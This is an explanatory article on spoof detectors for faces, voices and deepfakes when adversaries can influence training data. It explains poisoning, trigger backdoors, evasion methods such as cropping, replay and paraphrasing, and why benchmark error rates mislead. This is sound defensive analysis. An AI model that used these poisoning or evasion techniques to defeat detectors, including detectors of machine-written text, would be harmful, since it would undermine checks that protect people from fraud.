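# Telling genuine inputs from spoofs when an adversary controls the training data

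## Genuine inputs, spoofs and control of the training data

A spoof detector is a program trained on examples to tell genuine inputs from faked ones. Border agencies use spoof detectors at passport gates, banks use them when customers verify their identity by selfie or voice, and researchers have proposed similar programs for nuclear inspections and monitoring AI chips. In some of these settings, the people with a reason to submit fakes can also influence the training examples, and the usual methods of testing a classifier don't account for this.

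An automatic border gate photographs the traveller and compares the picture with the portrait in the passport. If a traveller with a stolen passport holds up a printed photograph of its owner, the comparison succeeds because the photograph shows the right face. The gate therefore also needs a spoof detector to check whether a living person is standing in front of the camera.

A *genuine input* is one that has the origin or property its presenter claims, and the designers of each application have to specify which of the two it tests. The gate tests origin, because the image must come from a live face at that moment. An inspector checking whether a sealed container holds plutonium tests a property, and the container's origin may not matter. A *spoof* is an input that someone has made or altered so that a checker will accept it as genuine.

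### How the detector learns and decides

To build the detector, a developer collects images of live faces and of printed photographs, screens and masks, and labels each one "genuine" or "spoof". A training algorithm then adjusts the classifier's numerical parameters so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained classifier can then score any new image. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 spoof-detection programs for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*. The scores in that evaluation ran from −1, for certainty that the image contained no attack, to +1, for certainty that it did.

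The operator picks a threshold score, and the gate turns away anyone whose image scores at or above it. A lower threshold catches more spoofs but also turns away more honest travellers.

A classifier learns whatever features separate the genuine examples from the spoofs, which might be glare, printing dots or the edge of the paper. In the NIST test, when the frame of the print or tablet and the holder's hands were in view, four of the programs missed no spoofs at a threshold that rejected 1% of genuine images. When NIST zoomed in so that the frame and hands fell outside the picture, error rates rose for every program, in some cases by a lot, though the best one still missed only 0.5% of the spoofs. Many of the programs had probably relied on the paper's edge, which an attacker can keep out of shot.

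### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

An adversary can help a spoof pass as genuine in more than one way. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, classifies attacks mainly by timing. Poisoning happens while the classifier is being trained, and evasion happens afterwards.

*Evasion* means designing an input to fool a classifier without touching its training data. At the gate, the traveller might print the photograph larger, use matt paper, or trim the edges. A white-box adversary, one who knows the classifier's internal workings, could instead calculate which small changes to the image would lower its score the most. A good deal of research has gone into this second kind of evasion. Kegelmeyer (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from Sandia National Laboratories, objects that most of the early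 papers gave the attacker unrealistic powers, such as full knowledge of every parameter and the freedom to change any pixel by any amount. Real attackers seem to prefer cheaper methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 evasive ones. Their makers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not computed anything. (Ngan and colleagues use "evasion" in another sense, for a person who wants the camera not to recognise them.)

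*Poisoning* means adding, altering, relabelling or withholding training examples so that the trained classifier makes mistakes. Suppose the border agency retrains its detector every year and counts everyone who passed the gate as a genuine example. A gang that already has a few photographs good enough to pass can keep sending them through. Next year's classifier learns to accept faces with a slight paper sheen as genuine, and somewhat worse photographs also begin to pass. A gang could also poison the detector until it rejected so many honest travellers that the agency switched it off.

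A *backdoor* is a flaw planted in the classifier that makes it err on inputs with a chosen *trigger* and behave normally otherwise. Here the gang gets photographs of people in red-framed glasses into the training set under the label "genuine". The finished detector accepts any photograph of a face in red-framed glasses and rejects other photographs. The attacker must act both during training, to teach the detector the trigger, and during use, to present it. Experiments on face recognition have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers. Attackers usually plant backdoors with poisoned examples, but someone who runs the training can plant one more directly.

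### Five degrees of control

How much a checker can rely on a detector depends greatly on how much influence the adversary has. Kegelmeyer recommends first writing down the adversary's goal, knowledge, capabilities, costs and strategy. For spoof detection, the most important capability is control over the examples, which has roughly five degrees.

| What the adversary controls | A real setting | What the checker can still trust |
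|---|---|---|
| Only the spoofs presented | Selfie checks by ID.me, an identity-verification company, for US benefit agencies | The training examples, their labels and the training run; test results, for the types of spoof in the test |
| Some training examples, but not their labels | VirusTotal, a service to which outsiders submit suspicious files | The labelling process; examples from other sources, if records show which they are; the training run |
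| The labels of some examples | Spam filters that learn from users' "spam" and "not spam" reports | The content of the messages; labels from the checker's own staff; the training run |
| The whole reference set | Enrolment of a customer's voice for telephone banking | The comparison procedure; the fact that a later input resembles, or does not resemble, the enrolled one |
| The training itself | Training that a company outsources to a cloud provider | The checker's own test inputs and the classifier's answers to them |

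ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of others to claim unemployment benefits during the pandemic. They chose what to put in front of the camera, but there is no sign that they influenced the training. Such an adversary can still do a lot of damage, but the checker can study the training data without wondering whether the adversary wrote any of it.

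VirusTotal differs because its collection of files is also used for training. In one incident, attackers submitted many similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family, which caused the family to be misclassified. Submitters to such services do not choose the labels, which come from antivirus signatures or some other outside process. Researchers call poisoning under that restriction "clean-label" poisoning. The restriction helps the defender, since clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors whose makers can also set the labels. However, attackers can still mislead a model through their choice of files, even when every label is correct.

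Email shows how easily an adversary can gain more control of the training data. Vassilev and colleagues report several large campaigns, around 2016, in which attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. Anyone who sends mail contributes examples. If a service also learns from its users' reports, a spammer with enough accounts can contribute labels too. The spammer then needs little skill to teach the classifier the wrong label for a chosen kind of email, because inserting several mislabeled examples of that kind is enough.

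The weak point in voice authentication is enrolment, which comes after training. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages. In training, the system learns from a large collection of voices how speakers differ. At enrolment, it records several samples from the new customer and condenses them into a list of numbers that summarises the voice. At each later call, it compares the caller with this stored reference and applies a threshold. The enrolment samples are the *reference set*, which determines what counts as genuine for that customer. If a fraudster opens an account in someone else's name and enrols a cloned voice, the system will accept the clone and reject the real person, even though every comparison works as designed. The same difficulty arises in a nuclear inspection that takes its standard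 of "genuine" from the inspected country's own objects.

In the last row, the adversary runs the training. Vassilev and colleagues include in this category attacks through the source code, third-party libraries and even the random number generator. Kegelmeyer describes an experiment in which researchers edited a face-recognition network so that it misidentified one chosen person and stayed accurate on everybody else. A customer who receives such a classifier can test it on some inputs, but the results guarantee nothing about inputs the customer has not tried.

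An adversary in a later row does not always have the powers listed in earlier ones. The fraudster with the cloned voice controls the whole reference set but has no influence on the general training. Vassilev and colleagues use a finer scheme of six capabilities, most of which fit the table. Control of the test inputs corresponds to the first row, control of training data with a limit on labels to the second, the same control without that limit to the third, and control of the source code or the model to the last. The fourth row is closest to control of all the training data. Their sixth capability, query access, could belong to an adversary in any row. An adversary who can submit inputs and see the answers can often find an input that evades the classifier in fewer than a thousand tries, with no other knowledge of it.

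### Measuring errors

A spoof detector can go wrong in two directions. The *missed-spoof rate* is the share of spoofs that it accepts as genuine, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of genuine inputs that it rejects as spoofs. If s(x) is the score of input x and t is the threshold, then

missed-spoof rate = P( s(x) < t, given that x is a spoof )

false-alarm rate = P( s(x) ≥ t, given that x is genuine ).

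The international standard for testing biometric spoof detectors, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), calls the missed-spoof rate APCER, short for "attack presentation classification error rate", and the false-alarm rate BPCER, in which "bona fide" takes the place of "attack". It requires testers to calculate APCER separately for each "species" of spoof, meaning each recipe for making one.

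An example in the standard shows why. Two systems face ten species of fake. The first catches every fake of nine species and none of the tenth, so it catches 90% overall. The second catches 85% of each species. The first system has the better average but is less secure, because an attacker who discovers the tenth recipe can get in every time. If something else keeps attackers from using that recipe, the first system is more secure. Real detectors also perform unevenly across types of spoof. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best program in the NIST face test missed none of the flexible silicone masks, while the best program on another type of spoof, which NIST chose not to name, missed 13%.

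Researchers often prefer a single number that does not depend on the choice of threshold. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where the missed-spoof rate equals the false-alarm rate. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds. The curve plots the share of spoofs caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen spoof scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine input (with ties counting half). A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

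AUROC and equal error rate can both look respectable even when one species of spoof always defeats the detector. Suppose the first system scores nine species higher than any genuine input and the tenth lower than any genuine input. If the ten species are equally common in the test, its AUROC is 0.9 and its equal error rate is 10%.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attack inputs that get the result the attacker wants, so its meaning varies with the attack. For a backdoor, it is usually the share of inputs containing the trigger that the classifier gets wrong. To get the traveller through the gate, the photograph has to pass the spoof detector and also match the passport. A blurred print might pass the detector but not match the passport. ISO/IEC has a separate measure for success against the whole system, the impostor attack presentation accept rate.

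None of these rates is a fixed property of a detector. Material, age, thickness, moisture and temperature all affect how a fake fingerprint performs, and ISO/IEC estimates that current materials alone yield tens of thousands of species of fake. Error rates measured with one set of fakes may not hold for another set, or for a more skilful tester. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* also reports wide differences between products in a US Department of Homeland Security test of 18 systems, six of them "active" (the user has to do something, such as blink or turn their head) and twelve passive.

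### What an alarm means when spoofs are rare

Even with accurate error rates, a border guard cannot work out how likely it is that a person the gate has stopped is cheating without also knowing how common spoofs are. For example, a detector that misses 5% of spoofs and wrongly flags 2% of genuine inputs might screen 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are spoofs.

| | Flagged as spoof | Accepted | Total |
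|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine inputs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Of the 293 flagged inputs, 95 are spoofs, or about 32%. Roughly two out of three people the guard pulls aside have done nothing wrong. The detector is not at fault here. Genuine inputs outnumber spoofs by 99 to 1, and 2% of a very large group comes to more than 95% of a small one. In general, if π is the share of spoofs among all inputs, m the missed-spoof rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

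share of flagged inputs that are spoofs = π(1 − m) / [ π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f ].

If only one input in a thousand is a spoof, the result drops to about 4.5%. This is one reason the right threshold depends on the application. Ngan and colleagues suggest keeping false alarms low where attacks are rare, as at border gates, and keeping missed spoofs low where fraud is expensive, as with bank account access.

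The calculation needs values for π, m and f, which an operator normally gets by running the detector on labelled test data. This works only if later inputs resemble the test data. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call this the stationarity assumption and argue that it fails against an intelligent adversary, because nobody can predict the number or kind of attacks. If the adversary also supplies the test data, all three values become unreliable.

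The adversary chooses the share of spoofs, and can send none during the trial and a thousand in the week after it. With 1,000 spoofs among 10,000 inputs and the same error rates, 84% of flagged inputs would be spoofs, and 50 spoofs would get through instead of the five the operator expected.

The measured missed-spoof rate is just as unreliable, because an adversary who provides the test spoofs can provide clumsy ones, such as photographs with visible edges, and save the good ones for later. Suppose the operator measures a rate of 5%, but the true rate for the good spoofs is 60%. If the next 100 spoofs are good ones, 60 get in, and only 17% of flagged inputs are spoofs. A backdoor is an extreme case, since the test doesn't measure the trigger's effect unless some test input happens to contain the trigger.

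The measured false-alarm rate depends on the test labels. Suppose 100 of the 9,900 test images labeled genuine are photographs that the adversary slipped in. A good detector flags 95 of them, and the test counts all 95 as false alarms. With 196 real false alarms, the measured rate is 2.9%. A corrupted detector that accepts all 100 photographs and raises the same 196 real false alarms has a measured rate of just under 2%. The operator would conclude that the corrupted detector was better, or would raise the good detector's threshold to reduce its false alarms, and so let in more spoofs. Collecting ten times as many test inputs from the same source would shrink the statistical margin of error but would not reduce these biases.

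## How far genuine and spoofed inputs can be told apart at all

A detector can use only the differences between genuine and spoofed inputs that reach its sensor. Whether any do depends first on whether the detector is testing an input's origin or one of its properties.

### Origin and property

Suppose a fraudster records a bank customer's voice and later plays the recording to the bank's telephone line. The recording is genuine if the bank tests for a property, such as human speech in the customer's voice, but it is a spoof if the bank tests for origin, which here means that the customer is speaking into the phone now. A bank needs to test for origin. The recording is also an attack under the ISO/IEC standard, which defines attacks by the intention to interfere with the system's policy, even though what is presented may be a person's real characteristics.

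Researchers who build speech datasets for training detectors disagree about whether a replayed recording of a real person is a spoof. *EchoFake* (Zhang, Huang and Ren, 2025) labels these recordings as spoofs. Its best detector caught 99.8% of them when the test used the same loudspeakers and microphones as the training data, but only 67.6% when the equipment, rooms and people speaking were new. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) labels the same kind of recording "bona fide". Its detector accepted 97.7% of them, which counts as a success under that label but would be a serious failure for a bank checking a caller's identity.

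In *ReplayFactor*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to judge separately whether speech is human or synthetic and whether it came through a loudspeaker. This cut the equal error rate on the harder EchoFake test from 11.9% to 3.1%. On Müller and colleagues' recordings, however, the same detector's F1 scores were only about 40% (F1 combines precision and recall, and 100% is perfect).

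Suppose a forger copies a machined metal part atom for atom. If an inspector wants to know only whether the part has the right alloy and dimensions, she should accept the copy, and for her purposes it is not a spoof. If she wants to know whether it is the same part that left the factory, she should reject it, but she can't identify it as a copy by measuring it. She needs evidence from outside the object, such as an unbroken seal or a record of who has held it. A treaty inspector faces the same choice between checking properties and checking identity when a country shows her nuclear material that matches a warhead's properties.

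Loudspeakers leave traces in a recording, so a detector of replayed speech has something to work with. A detector of perfect copies has nothing.

### Total variation distance

*Total variation distance* (TV) is the standard measure of how far genuine and spoofed inputs can be told apart. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two input distributions assign to the same event. TV ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no input could come from both.

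Imagine that the camera at a border gate records only how much a face shines.

| Shine | Live faces | Photographs | The smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Glossy | 20% | 40% | 20% |

The largest gap is 20 percentage points, for instance on the event "glossy", so TV is 0.2. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes the same quantity through the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller probabilities in the last column. The overlap is 0.8, so TV is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

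TV limits every detector, however clever. At a given threshold, a detector flags some set A of possible inputs. Its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of spoofs it catches, is the probability that a spoof falls in A. Its false-positive rate (FPR), which is the same thing as the false-alarm rate, is the probability that a genuine input falls in A. Therefore

TPR − FPR = P(a spoof falls in A) − P(a genuine input falls in A) ≤ TV,

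because TV is the largest such gap for any set. A detector that tosses a coin in doubtful cases only averages over several sets, so it can't do better. Since the missed-spoof rate is 1 − TPR, the two error rates must add up to at least 1 − TV.

A detector reaches this limit if it flags exactly the inputs that are more likely to come from a spoofer than from an honest person. At the imaginary gate, this detector flags glossy faces, so it catches 40% of the photographs and stops 20% of the honest travellers. If half of all inputs are spoofs, the lowest possible average error is (1 − TV)/2, which is 40% here.

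Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned the limit into a bound on AUROC. Plot TPR against FPR. The curve can't rise above the line TPR = FPR + TV, or above 1. Those two limits cut a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV from the corner of the unit square, so the area under the curve is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2. Multiplied out, this is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

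When TV = 0.2, the AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The best detector at the imaginary gate has an AUROC of 0.63. A detector could reach 0.68 only if a fifth of the photographs and a fifth of the live faces were unmistakable and the rest were impossible to tell apart.

Low false-alarm rates require much more separation. To catch 90% of spoofs while rejecting 1% of genuine inputs, a checker needs a TV of at least 0.89. By the same inequality, a detector's results give a lower bound on TV. In NIST's zoomed-in face test, the best program missed 0.5% of the spoofs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so the TV between those two collections of images was at least about 0.985.

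### Does better forgery make detection impossible?

Sadasivan and colleagues wrote about machine-written text, but their mathematics applies to any two sources. The pessimistic argument that people build on it has four premises.

1. On a single input, no detector can beat the limit that TV sets.
2. As forgery tools improve, the TV between their output and genuine inputs falls.
3. Nothing stops it from falling almost to zero.
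4. The checker has only one input to go on, and can't observe anything further.

So even the best detector will eventually do little better than guessing. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) reaches this conclusion for text and calls detection "a transient phenomenon".

The first premise is a theorem, but the second is an assumption, as Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge, and their evidence for it is thin. In one experiment, they trained small networks of different sizes on artificial text for which they could calculate TV exactly, and the larger networks came closer to the source. In the other, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model. There are far too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced each word or word fragment with its group's label. The estimated TV fell as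 the model grew. But merging words into groups can only hide differences, so the full texts may have stayed much further apart than the labels did.

An attack can also fool a detector without making spoofed inputs indistinguishable from genuine ones. Sadasivan and colleagues ran machine-written passages through an automatic paraphraser and tested a kind of detector that judges text by the probability a language model assigns to it. Paraphrasing lowered the detector's AUROC from 96.5% to 25.2%, which is far worse than the 50% expected from guessing, but reversing its scores would give 74.8%. By their bound, an AUROC that high requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least about 0.29 between the paraphrased and human passages.

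The third premise looks doubtful when a forger must imitate a whole population. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) think exact imitation of human writing would be very difficult because people are so diverse. Imitating one customer's voice is easier. Whether a physical spoof can be told from the real thing also depends on the sensor, since a printed face that looks real in an ordinary photograph is still flat, which a depth sensor could detect.

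### What more samples can restore

Chakraborty and colleagues object mainly to the fourth premise. Someone who wants to know whether a social-media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts, and if the posts are independent draws from the same source, each one adds evidence. At the imaginary gate, 150 independent images would include about 60 glossy ones if they all came from the photographs and about 30 if they all came from live faces. A checker who sets the cutoff at 45 will rarely be wrong, even though each image alone is very weak evidence.

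In general, the TV between sets of n independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, unless the two sources are identical. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving the distance quadruples the work. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) gives explicit bounds:

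1 − 2·exp(−n·TV²/2) ≤ TV for n samples ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)ⁿ.

If the total variation distance between genuine and spoofed inputs is 0.2 for a single sample, it takes at least 11 samples to raise it to 0.9, and 150 are always enough. Forgers can slow this down by mixing in genuine material. If half of their output is human-like, guaranteeing a distance of 0.9 takes four times as many samples.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs. Giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. Paraphrasing lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, but longer texts still helped. Schnell rightly sees no contradiction between the two camps, because Sadasivan and colleagues describe how detection gets harder as the sources become more alike, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe how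 well a checker can use whatever difference remains.

Additional samples can provide less evidence when they are not independent. A hundred and fifty frames of one photograph in front of a camera share the same paper, printer and lighting, so they provide little more evidence than one frame. Sentences in an essay are also related, because they share a topic and an author. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to such cases with a number ρ, which runs from 0 for independent samples to 1 when earlier samples fully determine what to expect of the next. The number of samples needed grows with ρ and with the size of each group of related samples. If all the samples belong to one strongly related group, the number needed can grow as fast as the number available.

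A gang can exploit this by submitting each photograph once, under a different name, so that the agency never knows which inputs belong together. The gang can also switch to a new kind of print once the old one begins to attract attention, so the samples no longer come from one source.

If the two sources are identical, as with the perfect copy, TV stays at zero however many samples the checker takes, so the checker has to observe something else. For the replayed voice, the bank can ask the caller to read out a random sentence, which the fraudster's recording won't contain. In Schnell's terms, the questioner gets some control over the two distributions and can choose questions that make them differ more. A fraudster with a live voice-cloning program can also read out the sentence, but the bank is then testing for a different spoof, with a different TV.

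### Incidental cues and costly ones

TV counts every difference equally, even those a forger could easily remove, but a detector's security depends heavily on which differences it uses. An *incidental cue* separates genuine from spoofed examples because of how someone happened to make the spoofs or collect the data. Print texture is an incidental cue, and so are many of the faint artefacts that speech synthesis leaves. A *costly cue* is one that a forger can reproduce only at great expense, ideally about as much as the real thing would cost. A camera that measures depth forces the gang to make masks instead of prints, and people who want to verify claims about AI training have looked for a similar cue in the energy that training consumes.

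Image detectors offer an example of the incidental kind. In GenImage, a large dataset for training them, the natural images are JPEG files and the generated ones are uncompressed. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) found that detectors trained on this dataset were much more likely to call a generated image natural once it was compressed. Compression might have destroyed the traces of generation, so the researchers also compressed real photographs, which have no such traces. The more they compressed these photographs, the better the detectors recognised them as natural, because the detectors had partly learned to detect JPEG compression.

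Speech detectors have learned to use silence as a cue. In the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, a standard benchmark, genuine recordings have longer silences at the beginning and end than spoofed ones. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the length of the opening silence alone separates the two classes well above chance. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) added four seconds of silence to the start of every spoofed recording. For one detector, the detection cost (a weighted sum of missed spoofs and false alarms) rose to about 65 times its former value. It still rose about seventeenfold when the training data also included a newer collection with the same bias.

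When Rubio and colleagues trained a detector on recordings with trimmed silences, its detection cost rose by only half, from 0.20 to 0.30. The first detector's cost rose far more, from 0.004 to roughly 0.26, but even without the silence cue it did no worse than the second on this benchmark. Removing an incidental cue from training can therefore worsen detection, though training on trimmed recordings did hold up better on newer collections.

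Rubio and colleagues want detectors to learn "intrinsic" traces of synthesis, such as irregularities in the sound wave, rather than accidents of the production process. But an attacker can sometimes hide intrinsic traces with just a loudspeaker and a microphone. When Müller and colleagues played synthetic speech through loudspeakers and re-recorded it, their best detector's equal error rate rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. Adding noise to the original files had little effect, so the replay had probably masked the synthesis artefacts themselves.

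Ordinary training doesn't favor the cue that costs more to forge, because the training algorithm only lowers the error on the examples it has. Suppose the edge of the paper identifies 99% of the training photographs and the flatness of the face identifies 95%. A classifier that uses the edge has almost no errors left to correct, so also learning about flatness would barely lower the error.

Using both cues is not necessarily safer. *Stay-Positive* (2025) describes how a detector can learn to call an image fake only when it has the traces of a generator *and* lacks those of WEBP, another compression format. A forger can then get a fake past the detector by saving it as WEBP, even though the generator's traces are still there. Developers can remove known shortcuts, for example by compressing all the images the same way, but *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) points out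 that detectors can still overfit to ones nobody has noticed.

Relying on incidental cues also harms honest people. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. Several early detectors relied on how predictable a text was, and people writing in a second language often write predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so the detectors classified more of the essays as human after a machine had rewritten parts of them.

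### The best possible detector and the trained one

These bounds concern an ideal detector that knows exactly how likely each source is to produce each input. A real detector has to learn these probabilities from examples, some of which an adversary may have supplied. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) argues that neither side in the dispute over text accounts for genuine inputs whose distribution is unknown and differs from person to person.

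A high TV then guarantees very little. Suppose the gate's camera is so good that no photograph could pass for a live face. TV is 1, and a perfect detector exists. But if the gang has planted its red-glasses backdoor, the trained detector still accepts any photograph with that trigger. The theorem only limits how well a detector can do, so a trained detector can do much worse. Showing the detector more samples doesn't help either, because it will accept every photograph with the red-framed glasses.

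## Spoofs that the training data did not contain

A trained detector can perform far worse than the best possible one even when nobody has tampered with its training data. The border agency may have collected its photographs honestly and labelled every one correctly, but the gang can still hold up to the camera something that none of them show.

### Held-out tests

Developers usually test a detector on a random part of their data that they kept out of training. If the agency's photographs came from two printers, so did the test photographs, and the result shows only how well the detector handles photographs from those printers. A *held-out test* is stricter, because developers leave a whole type of spoof out of training and then test on it.

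Researchers who test a detector on a type of spoof left out of its training have to decide what counts as a type. *DINO-VPT* (2026), a study of face detectors, uses a benchmark of 28,706 images of 1,800 people, in which every person appears in every type of attack. In one test, detectors train on digitally altered faces and are tested on physical spoofs, and another test does the reverse. A different design leaves an entire dataset out of training, along with its cameras, rooms and people. Face researchers commonly train on three well-known datasets and test on a fourth, and *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) adds a harder version with only two for training. The same design would suit other classifiers, such as those proposed for monitoring AI chips.

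*Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) turns the idea into a number. Its detectors learn from one of four datasets at a time and face a test on each of the four, which gives 16 combinations. If A(s,t) is the error of a detector trained on dataset s and tested on dataset t, then

gap = average of A(s,t) over the 12 pairs with s ≠ t − average of A(s,t) over the 4 pairs with s = t.

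The error here is the *average classification error rate* (ACER), the mean of the missed-spoof rate and the false-alarm rate. The threshold is fixed on separate development data before the test, as it would have to be in real use.

Even a held-out test tends to flatter a detector, because researchers can only leave out spoofs that they already have.

### Faces

Within a single dataset, face detectors now make few errors. *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) tested several networks on 22,033 video frames taken at distances of 1 to 100 metres. The best had an ACER of 2.0% and the worst 7.0%. All of them were better at recognising spoofs than at recognising real people, so most of the trouble was false alarms. (Frames from the same video are closely related, so the effective sample is smaller than it looks.)

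Errors can stay low on an unfamiliar type of spoof if everything else is familiar. *Optimizing DINOv2 with Registers for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) adapted a large pretrained image model and tested it on attacks left out of training, with the training and test data both drawn from the SiW dataset. The average classification error rate (ACER) was 0.625%, against 0.83% for the best earlier method, even though the calculation used the worst attack type instead of the average across types. The paper calls this a significant improvement, but the new figure has a spread of about half a percentage point either way, more than twice the difference between the two methods.

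A change of setting can hurt performance more. *Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture* (2026) used cameras built into glasses. When trained on recordings made while moving around and tested on recordings made in a car, the best method had an ACER of 19.2%. Nearly all of its errors were false alarms. At a threshold that let through 1% of spoofs, it rejected 38% of genuine users. Several other methods missed no spoofs, but only because they rejected an even larger share of genuine users. The interval for that 19.2% ACER runs from 0% to 99%, so the study is better evidence that performance can drop sharply than of how much it usually drops.

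### Voices

Speech researchers have much larger held-out tests. The ASVspoof 2019 test contained spoofs from 13 speech-generation programs absent from the training and development data. *Audio Anti-Spoofing Detection* (Li, Ahmadiadli and Zhang, 2024) lists several detectors with equal error rates of 1% to 2% on this test. These low rates are limited evidence of success against unseen spoofs, because all the recordings were clean and the unequal silences described earlier helped the detectors somewhat. For the 2021 edition, the organisers sent recordings through real telephone systems. Two detectors' error rates rose from 1.1% and 1.8% on the 2019 test to 6.9% and 6.4% on the 2021 test.

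*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the next edition, which was harder still. Outside contributors built the spoofs in two rounds. The organisers trained stand-in detectors on speech that the first group generated, and the second group then tuned its voice-cloning programs against those detectors. The main test had 138,688 genuine and 542,086 spoofed recordings. The 16 types of attack and 737 speakers in it were all absent from the training data. Volunteers recorded the genuine speech by reading audiobooks on their own equipment instead of in a studio, and the organisers trimmed the silence from both ends of each test recording.

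AASIST and RawNet2, two detectors that had done well in earlier editions, had equal error rates of 29% and 36% even after the organisers retrained them on the new training data. The best team restricted to that data reached 8.6%. Teams in the "open" condition could also use models pretrained on large amounts of other speech, and the best of them reached 2.6%.

The teams had some information about these attacks. For part of the competition, each team could submit up to four times a day and see its results on a subset of the test. Some test attacks were also variants of attacks in the development data, but this similarity didn't always help. The hardest attack in the open condition was a publicly released version of YourTTS, a voice-cloning program, and the development data contained another version of the same program.

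For a fuller evaluation in *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) asked leading teams from the open condition to run their detectors on other collections, and four teams agreed. Each test used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 spoofed recordings.

| Test recordings | Equal error rates of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% to 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% to 26.6% |
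| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 13.1% to 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 10.6% to 14.9% |
| In-the-Wild (celebrities and politicians, from the internet) | 6.9% to 14.7% |

The four new detectors did worst on the 2019 recordings because part of what they had learned about separating genuine from spoofed speech in one collection did not apply to another. The spoofs were not too advanced to detect, since much older detectors trained on matching data have error rates of only 1% to 2% on the same recordings.

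Old spoofing methods can also be hard to detect within a single competition. Among teams restricted to the official training data, the most difficult attack in the main comparison was MaryTTS, which joins fragments of recorded speech and predates modern neural synthesis. Two of the newest voice-cloning programs were the easiest to detect. For teams using pretrained models, MaryTTS was one of the easiest.

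The equal error rate also hides a practical problem, because it uses the threshold that turns out best once the answers are known. A bank has to pick one beforehand. The ASVspoof 5 organisers therefore also fixed a threshold in advance, on the assumption that 5% of recordings are spoofs and that missing one costs ten times as much as a false alarm. They measured

cost = 1.9 × false-alarm rate + missed-spoof rate,

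so a detector that accepts everything has a cost of 1. The team with the best equal error rate, 2.6%, had a cost of exactly 1 at the fixed threshold, because all its scores fell on the "genuine" side. The third-placed team, with an equal error rate of 3.4%, had a cost of 0.14. As Wang and colleagues show, a simple rescaling of the winner's scores would have fixed most of this. But rescaling depends on data that resemble the later inputs, and a bank that meets a new kind of spoof won't have any.

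### Deepfakes in circulation

All the spoofs in ASVspoof 5 came from people who were helping to build a benchmark. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead collected material that social-media users, journalists and others had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites in 52 languages. They tested three open-source detectors for each medium, first as published and then after further training on 60% of the collection, with the other 40% as the test set. The table gives the average AUROC for each group of three detectors.

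| | Original benchmarks | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After retraining | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 39% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 81% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 18% |

Chandra and colleagues summarise the fall as 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their detailed results give about 41% for video. These percentages understate the damage, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50. Detectors that fall from 1.00 to 0.51 do barely better than that. AASIST fell from 1.00 to 0.43, so it ranked genuine recordings as more suspicious than fakes slightly more often than not.

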